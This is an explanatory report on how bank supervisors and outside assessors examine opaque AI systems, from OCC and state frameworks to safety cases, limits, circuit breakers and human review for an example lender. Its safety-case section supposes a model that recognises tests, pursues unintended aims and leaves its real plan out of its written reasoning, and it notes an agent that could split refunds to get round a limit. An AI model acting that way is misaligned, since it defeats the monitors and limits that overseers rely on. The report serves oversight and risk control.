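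The examiner didn't need to understand a language model for this exchange, but other weak answers sound strong to a listener who doesn't know the subject. If the lender reports that version 4.3 of its credit model scored 0.80 on the 2024 loans, an examiner needs some training in statistics to ask whether the developers had used the same loans to refit it. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the US Treasury issued an AI lexicon and a risk management framework in February, the first of six planned resources for banks. A shared vocabulary helps both examiners and firms, but an examiner who knows the definition of overfitting may not suspect it in a particular test report. Supervisors with few specialists should probably assign them to the systems that could do the most harm and let generalists handle the rest.

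### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) introduced a framework for examinations like this one. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for all artificial intelligence, including ordinary credit models. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out, so the framework covers the dispute agent. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

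The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Two of the components appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are illustrations, not the OCC's own.

| Pillar | Components | A question for the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which disputes may the agent never decide? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much harm could the agent do in a month, and could the lender undo it? |
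| Control | Human approval or monitoring; managing model risk; how the bank governs its data; privacy; legal compliance; cybersecurity | Who can stop a payment before it leaves, and how? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human approval or monitoring; tracking of performance; reporting and transparency | When did the board last see a figure for wrongful refusals? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who settles disputes if the vendor's service fails for three days? |
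| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Who outside the disputes team last tried to prove the agent wrong? |

Under the framework, a bank may rank its AI systems by the consequences of a failure, how independently each system acts and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

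The OCC's new framework partly answers the complaint that older guidance required the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is now one factor among several, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how wide the system's permissions are. A bank can lower its risk by narrowing those permissions even if it can't make the model easier to understand.

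A bank's ranking of its AI systems by risk can be wrong if the bank misjudges how staff use them. A drafting tool belongs near the bottom only if someone reads its drafts. If employees start pasting them unread into letters to customers, the tool's risk rises even though the software hasn't changed. An examiner can ask for ten recent drafts and compare them with the letters the bank sent.

The framework also separates two kinds of human control. According to Morrison Foerster, a person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and must have both the authority and the practical ability to step in. That practical ability depends on volume, which the framework lists among the factors that may determine how much human involvement is appropriate. If disputes arrived evenly day and night, one employee watching the agent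 would have about two minutes for each. In a busy hour with 120 disputes, that would fall to 30 seconds, too little time to read a receipt and a hotel's terms.

Some components address problems that older guidance had little reason to consider. A bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and may plan for outside AI agents that deal with it through its ordinary channels. The example lender should expect such agents, because customers' own agents could soon be filing disputes at all hours and rewording each one until it succeeds.

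### A framework that sets no expectations for banks

The OCC wrote its supervisory framework for its examiners. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, and it contains no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The wording is therefore cautious. A bank's controls "could" increase with the potential consequences, and risky uses "may" warrant closer oversight.

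The OCC has decent reasons for this restraint. It expects both the technology and its own understanding to change, so a detailed rule might soon be wrong. It also has a legal reason to avoid anything that resembles a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the 2011 model risk guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act despite its label, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The act requires agencies to send rules to Congress before they take effect.

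Banks will probably study the framework closely, since they typically comply closely with guidance of this kind even though it isn't binding (Schroeder 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). According to the article in American Banker, examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their generative AI, whatever the guidance leaves out. Banks can therefore expect these questions without knowing which answers examiners will accept.

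US bank examiners have limited power to act on a bad answer. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised a rule that limits formal criticism of banks. The main tool is a Matter Requiring Attention, a finding that the bank must correct and present to its board. *FinReg Focus* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, explains that examiners may now issue one only for a breach of a banking or related law, or for imprudent conduct. Such conduct must have caused material financial harm, or be reasonably expected to cause it or to endanger the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation", but they can't require the bank to act on it and don't track whether it does.

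If the 41 wrongly refused refunds averaged $310, the example lender's customers lost $12,710, which is so small relative to a bank's capital that examiners couldn't object on financial grounds. But the refusals may have broken US law, which gives credit-card customers a right to dispute billing errors. The OCC has proposed to narrow the legal grounds too, by requiring a "substantive" violation, for instance one that forms a pattern or causes more than minimal harm to customers. Forty-one refusals with the same cause might well qualify.

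Suppose the examiners had come in August, before the old hotel terms did any damage, and had noticed that the dashboard couldn't detect wrongful refusals. The lender would have broken no law and lost no money. The examiners could probably have made only an observation, which the lender was free to ignore, and would have had to wait for customers to lose money before demanding a change.

The agencies wanted to concentrate supervision on material financial risks, and Forvis Mazars expect fewer formal findings that rest only on gaps in process, governance or documentation. Examiners should not pursue a bank over a missing signature if its model is sound. The agencies can still act early against a weakness that threatens serious losses, and they apply a lower threshold to banks with greater risks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat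 on the Senate Banking Committee nevertheless wants them to scrap the recent limits on criticism because the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. This objection seems right for systems such as the dispute agent. When nobody can inspect the model, weak controls are often the only warning before harm occurs, and examiners now find it hardest to demand a remedy for this kind of defect.

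### The state supervisors' playbook

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state authorities supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI framework on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's. Its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the framework as a resource for examiners of state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms. The framework sets out questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk.

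The playbook also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). If the example lender had a state charter, examiners could therefore use the same playbook for its credit model and its dispute agent. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision. This led to more concrete expectations for how firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). The OCC, by contrast, said its framework sets no such expectations.

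The 79% is a share of banks, not of their business, and the largest US banks mostly have national charters. State examiners will often visit a small bank that bought all its AI and has no staff who could have built it. A fixed list of questions helps both sides there. The bank can rehearse its answers, but rehearsing for a document request mostly means keeping the documents, which is what the examiner wanted. Prepared answers are more of a problem in interviews, where an examiner needs follow-up questions that are not on the list.

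### Supervisors in Europe and Britain

Workshops like those the ECB held with 13 banks in 2025 let a supervisor compare firms in ways no single firm can. None of the 13 let its models keep learning after release, so examiners who find another bank that does will know to ask why. But a bank is unlikely to tell its supervisor much about controls that don't work.

The ECB can be much more demanding when it chooses. The 2013 regulation that made it a bank supervisor lets it require documents, examine records, obtain written or oral explanations from a bank's staff and inspect the premises. These powers also cover companies to which a bank has outsourced work. A bank needs the ECB's permission before it uses its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold, so it has to show that the models are acceptable. The dispute agent doesn't need this permission because it isn't used to calculate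 capital.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has tried getting involved before a system is in general use. Under its AI Live Testing scheme, which began in late 2025, firms apply with a system that is nearly ready and work with the regulator on how to test, monitor and control it as they introduce it to real customers. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The regulator can raise problems while they are still easy to fix, and its staff learn how the systems work. But the scheme is voluntary, so firms with something to hide are unlikely to apply. The regulator may also find it awkward to criticise checks it helped design. It could reduce this problem by giving the later examination to people who had no part in the scheme.

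Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give authorities full access to the system's documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, remotely where appropriate. For a bank's credit model, the authority will normally be the national supervisor that already oversees the bank. The authority may also demand the source code through a reasoned request, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

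These conditions protect trade secrets, and with a neural network they hinder the supervisor less than one might expect. The program that trains the lender's credit model could be a few hundred lines long. An expert might find a mistake in it, such as an income band with the wrong limits, but the weights, not the program, contain what the model learned. The authority would learn more about how the model treats people with short credit histories by running it on their applications. The right to data is more useful than access to the program, since it would let the authority check whether the refit used the test loans.

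The Act also penalises firms for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, though the authority first has to discover that it was misled. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of the firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized firms.

### Risk reports and safety cases from AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI have no supervisor with a bank examiner's experience or routine access. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from them and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. Elsewhere, outside assessors mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, and they often start with the developer's written argument that its models are safe enough.

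A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system would not try to cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

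Developers can combine several of these. In simplified form, the chance of a disaster caused by a model's own bad aims is

P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(gets past the controls, if it tries)

With invented values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.002. But suppose the evidence about what the model would try comes from tests it may have recognised, and the main control relies on the model's written reasoning, which may omit the real plan. If 0.5 is a fairer value than 0.1 for both of these factors, the product is 0.05, which is 25 times higher. An assessor should therefore ask what single mistake could weaken several parts of the argument at once.

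Safety cases can also fail because their writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the task as paperwork.

A risk report estimates how much danger a developer's models pose at a given date and sets out the evidence. In one such report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

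METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and to training meant to align the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's main reason corresponds to the first factor in the formula, which grows as models improve. Its agreement about July 2026 therefore doesn't safely extend to a more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

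METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold an example, such as preventing others from copying an attack, but leaving it out can still make the company's argument look stronger than it is. METR sensibly disclosed which way the withheld examples had moved its opinion. Assessors could do this in every review, since it seldom reveals the withheld details.

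### Assessors who work inside the company

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access much like that of employees, and likened them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

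A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
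| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI may request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information |

Access like an employee's is valuable because it lets an assessor find things that nobody thought to include in the scope. The examiners at the example lender found the fifteenth system this way, by looking through invoices. OpenAI's four assessors, however, can notice one another's mistakes, and four organisations are harder for a company to win over than one. The importance of either company's right to redact depends on who settles disputes over whether a passage is confidential. An assessor can at least mark where text has been removed and count the removals.

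AI assessors are less independent than bank examiners. A bank can't end its examiners' visits, choose who comes or edit their findings, whereas AI developers invite their assessors and could stop inviting them. Even examiners with legal powers can grow too close to a bank they see every day. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. In his report, he described excessive deference to banks and a reluctance to speak up. Supervisors can limit this risk by rotating staff, and AI assessors could do the same, although few people have the skills to replace them.

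According to Reuters (December 2026), the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline will not necessarily have broken the law.

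Assessors also need employees who feel able to answer frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

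Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, employees who aren't sure what the rules allow may now tell assessors as little as possible. A company could help by giving staff and assessors the same written rules on what they may discuss, and by letting assessors interview staff without a manager present.

Under US law, it is a crime to corruptly obstruct a federal examination of a bank, and a bank may not punish employees for reporting possible violations of the law to its regulator. Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff at AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover reports to a private assessor such as METR.

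## Limits and safeguards when understanding stays incomplete

A supervisor may finish its tests and interviews and still not know how a system reaches its outputs. The supervisor can then forbid the system or allow it on conditions that limit the harm from its errors.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing a firm to use a complex model that falls short of the required explainability if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would have to consider how risky the use is. The firm would also need safeguards, such as closer monitoring, human oversight, automatic halts, and frequent tests, some run by outsiders, of whether the outputs stay consistent. If the model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to stop using it quickly.

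They argue that a ban on such models could keep banks and insurers from managing risk and serving customers better. But they don't define how much better counts as "significantly", or how small a gap counts as limited. A supervisor should set both thresholds before it sees a firm's results, because otherwise every firm will argue that its own gap is limited.

If applied strictly, this explainability waiver would exclude the example lender's dispute agent, because the gap for a language model is very large. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms may have to limit such models to low-risk activities. The waiver fits the lender's credit model better, but that model already has a readable alternative.

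### Whether the opaque model is good enough to justify a waiver

Simpler models often do about as well as complex ones in credit scoring, though the evidence is mixed. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several, especially those that combine many models, predicted better than logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards. In 2021 Björn Gunnarsson and colleagues found that deep neural networks did no better than shallower ones, and that a method combining many decision trees did best. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, a team from Duke University entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones it had tried. Some complexity therefore seems to improve predictions, but a deep network may be the wrong kind. A loan application is a short table of numbers that lenders already know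 to be related to repayment, so it contains less for a network to learn than photographs or text do.

According to the consultancy Jaywing, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has questioned firms' tendency to choose complex models by default. Jaywing suggests asking whether a gain below 5% justifies the complexity. The lender's network beat its scorecard on AUC by 4% for the 2024 loans and by just over 1% for the 2025 loans.

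A lender can convert these figures into defaults. Suppose it had refused the riskiest fifth of the 10,000 borrowers in each test. With typical distributions of scores, it would have approved about 155 of the 400 defaulters from 2024 using the network, and about 176 using the scorecard. For 2025, it would have approved about 190 and 197. If each default costs $6,000, the network would have saved about $126,000 in 2024 but only $42,000 in 2025, which may not cover the extra testing that a waiver requires.

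Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want developers to compare complex models with simpler ones on substantially different inputs. The network would do poorly in this comparison too, because its accuracy fell more than the scorecard's when the loans changed. On this evidence, the lender should return to the scorecard and keep the network as a challenger model until a refit gives it a clear lead over the scorecard again.

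The dispute agent has no such alternative, so the lender has to compare the agent with its own staff. If experienced employees get 3% of disputes wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, the lender has a good case for using the agent, but only for the kinds of dispute it compared.

### Narrower use, limits, halts and fallbacks

Narrowing what the agent is used for protects against failures in cases that nobody has tested. The lender could have an employee handle every complaint that involves several transactions. A fixed rule should sort the complaints, for instance by counting the transactions the customer selected on the form, because an agent that misreads complaints may also misjudge which ones it can handle.

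Spending limits protect against large losses, including those from causes nobody foresaw. The lender needs a limit for each refund, each customer and the whole day, because an agent limited only to $500 per refund could split a larger refund into several. If the agent normally pays out about $32,000 a day, a daily limit of $50,000 leaves room for busy days and caps what the lender can lose before someone checks the accounts the next morning. The payment system has to enforce these limits, because limits that exist only in the agent's instructions depend on the model that the lender doesn't understand.

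A spending limit protects the lender much better than its customers, because wrongly refusing a refund costs the lender nothing.

An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, stops the system when a measurement leaves its normal range. The lender has to choose the range and the measurement period together. Suppose the agent normally refuses 30% of disputes and the halt triggers above 36%. In an hour with 28 disputes, chance alone would trigger it about one time in five, and staff would soon learn to restart the system without checking. Over a day with 667 disputes, chance would trigger it less than once in five years, though a real change in the complaints, such as after an airline's collapse, could trigger it more often.

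The daily halt would catch a sudden, widespread failure. It would have missed the outdated hotel terms, which affected 64 refusals in about three months, or roughly one dispute in a thousand.

Stopping a system can do harm. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some industry and academic experts worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. The group also discussed whether agents might act too fast for the usual steps of raising an alarm and deciding to intervene. Both concerns are reasons to decide beforehand what triggers a halt and what takes over.

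If the lender has kept the old scorecard working, it can switch the credit model back to it within minutes. The agent is harder to replace. If an employee needs 12 minutes for a dispute, 20,000 disputes a month take 4,000 hours, or about 28 full-time staff. A lender that kept only eight employees for this work could settle about 5,800 disputes a month, leaving more than 14,000 unresolved. US law generally gives a card issuer no more than 90 days to resolve a billing dispute. During a halt, the lender could automatically pay every claim below, say, $25 and have the employees decide the rest.

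Besides reading the plan, the lender should test it by switching the agent off for an ordinary working day. It might find that the employees' own software sends documents to the same vendor's model for summaries, so the agent and that software would fail together. Supervisors are also considering larger-scale fallbacks. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has raised the possibility of systems that let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

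### Capital floors

Banks must fund themselves partly with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Some banks may calculate the amount with their own models instead of the regulator's standard method, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give Intesa Sanpaolo as an example of a bank that has used machine learning for this. A model that underestimates risk leaves the bank with too little capital. An output floor limits the error:

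required capital = max(model's figure, floor × standard figure)

Suppose the standard method requires a bank to hold 100 in capital, and the bank's own model produces a figure of 60. A floor of 72.5%, the level in the international Basel III standards, raises the requirement to 72.5, and a stricter floor of 85% raises it to 85. If the bank really needs 80, the Basel floor reduces the shortfall from 20 to 7.5 and the stricter one removes it. This works even if nobody understands the model. But if the model was right and the bank needed only 60, the stricter floor makes it hold 25 more than necessary and gives it less reason to build a good model.

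As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI models that perform well, but with a stricter floor or only for certain risks and exposures. The floor's effect would depend on what it applied to. Under Basel III, the total for the whole bank can't fall below 72.5% of the standard total. Suppose a bank has two loan portfolios with standard figures of 100 each, and an opaque model gives 60 for one while another model gives 90 for the other. The total of 150 is already above the floor of 145, so the floor changes nothing, even if the opaque model is badly wrong. The same floor applied to the opaque model alone would raise its figure from 60 to 72.5.

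Capital protects depositors and the financial system. It does nothing for an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

### Approving each action or watching the system

Firms often propose human review to catch what other safeguards miss. A person "in the loop" approves each action and can prevent an unrecoverable payment, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and can notice patterns that aren't visible in any single dispute. Approving each action takes far more staff time than monitoring. At three minutes each, 20,000 approvals a month would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff.

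As AI agents do more, firms are moving from approval towards monitoring. A review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a spectrum from people using AI as a tool to people setting its boundaries and overseeing outcomes, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.

In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had doubts about relying on a human in the loop and suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important. In June, Breeden told a central banking conference that having a person in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" and that firms might need more sophisticated governance. This was a change for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were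 enough (Seers, 2026).

The officials seem right about volume, and a manager who is accountable for the results has a reason to pay for controls that work. But accountability mostly takes effect after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. A manager accountable for 20,000 disputes a month still needs people to examine some of them closely.

### How often reviewers catch errors

People who review automated outputs tend to rely on them too much and discount evidence against them, which psychologists call automation bias. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments with or without a machine's recommendation. The recommendations barely changed overall performance, and both groups did worse than the machine alone. When the machine was wrong,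 clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't.

The strength of the effect varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI.

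Some of these results may overstate automation bias among professionals. Of the 13 studies compared in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing realistic tasks, while five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. An experienced disputes employee should therefore do better than those participants, unless reviewing 400 cases a day makes the employee bored and inattentive.

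Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of an AI agent's mistakes as the agent improves and makes fewer of them.

Reviewers can also reject good outputs. Barot cites forecasting experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when these had up to twice the error rate. This can make a review harmful. Suppose the agent decides 200 of 20,000 disputes wrongly, and reviewers catch a third of the mistakes but also overturn 1% of the correct decisions. Then

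133 missed + 198 spoiled = 331 wrong decisions

which is more than the agent made alone. With an agent this accurate, reviewers who catch a third of its mistakes must spoil fewer than about one correct decision in 300 for the review to help. A lender that counts only the mistakes its staff caught would never notice the difference.

### When review works

Reviewers need to form their own view before they see the system's answer. Barot compares five ways of arranging a review and prefers two that allow this. In one, the employee considers the case first and then sees the system's suggestion as an alternative. In the other, the employee and the system decide separately, and a third person settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from whom. The second arrangement would also reduce how often a single reviewer overturns a good decision. It is expensive because the employee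 has to do the whole job, so the lender can afford it only for a sample of cases and for the largest sums.

Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to disagree. Barot notes that people follow an algorithm more closely when they have very little time or when disagreeing would make them personally responsible for a mistake. If an employee must write a paragraph to refuse a refund but only click once to approve it, the lender has made approval the safe choice. Training with real examples of where the system is reliable and where it fails can help. In experiments Barot describes, people trained this way became better at deciding when to rely on the system.

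Evidence is more useful to a reviewer than a bare answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on a test of a tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in debt cases. With the tool, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance owed. The dispute agent could likewise show the receipt and the relevant sentence of the hotel's terms next to its proposed decision. However, an employee who sees only those passages may miss a document that the agent overlooked.

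The lender should measure its reviewers by planting mistakes. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer this way as it checked financial briefs against company statements. When the reviewer could look up only one line of a statement, it caught about a third of the planted errors, and each extra lookup added less. The lender can use the same method on its employees, though the AI's result doesn't transfer directly to people. If the lender adds 50 wrong refunds a month to the review queue and its employees stop 20, it knows the review catches about 40% of such mistakes. It must cancel the other 30 before any money is paid out.

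A review that never changes a decision may also not count legally. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision. Barot explains that a bank employee formally made the decision, but employees systematically followed the score.

### Conditions for the example lender

| Safeguard | Credit model | Dispute agent |
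|---|---|---|
| Narrower use | Personal loans only; an underwriter decides for people with short credit histories | One transaction per complaint |
| Limits | A maximum loan size | Maximum refunds per payment, per customer and per day |
| Automatic halt | A sudden change in the approval rate or in the inputs | A jump in refusals or in total refunds |
| Fallback | The scorecard | Employees, with small claims paid automatically |
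| Human review | Applicants close to the threshold | Approval of refunds above $500; separate decisions on 300 random disputes a month |
| Capital floor | Only if the lender also uses the model to calculate capital | None |

The lender should write down in advance which findings would make it stop using each system, because once a problem appears it will be easy to find reasons to delay. It should stop using the credit model if the model no longer beats the scorecard on new loans, since greater accuracy was the only reason to accept its opacity, or if the model relies on something the lender may not lawfully use. In either case the lender can switch to the scorecard the same day, so it has little reason to wait.

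A single payment above a limit should be enough to stop the agent, even if the customer deserved the money. The supervisor allowed a system that nobody understands because the limits were supposed to hold, and one such payment shows that they don't. Ordinary mistakes need a higher threshold. If the lender tolerates an error rate of 1%, it should expect about three mistakes in each monthly sample of 300. At that rate, chance would produce eight or more only about once in 80 months, so eight should stop the agent. Fewer mistakes may still reveal a pattern, such as the outdated hotel terms, that warrants narrowing the agent's use.

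### Frequent mistakes and rare catastrophes

These conditions suit the lender because its mistakes are mostly frequent, small and reversible. Wrong refunds show up in samples, and the lender can repay a customer it wrongly refused. Suppose the agent makes 200 mistakes a month that cost $80 each, or $16,000 in total. A system with a one in 10,000 chance each month of losing $160 million has the same expected loss, but a 99% chance of running for ten years without a failure. During those years, monthly samples would find nothing and reviewers would learn to expect the system to be right. If it then failed, a halt might trigger only after the money was lost.

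The worst failures may also hit many firms at once. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank warned that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and pressure on firms' cash. Each agent might stay within its own firm's limits while all of them sold the same bonds. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that such failures can be correlated even when the underlying models differ. Breeden has said that the Bank is considering market-wide halts, and it is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of agents make them herd.

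For rare and irreversible harm, the most dependable of these safeguards is to withhold the ability to cause it. The dispute agent can't start a run on the bond market because the lender never gave it access to that market. A firm loses this protection when the agent needs the same ability to do its job, as a bond-trading agent does.
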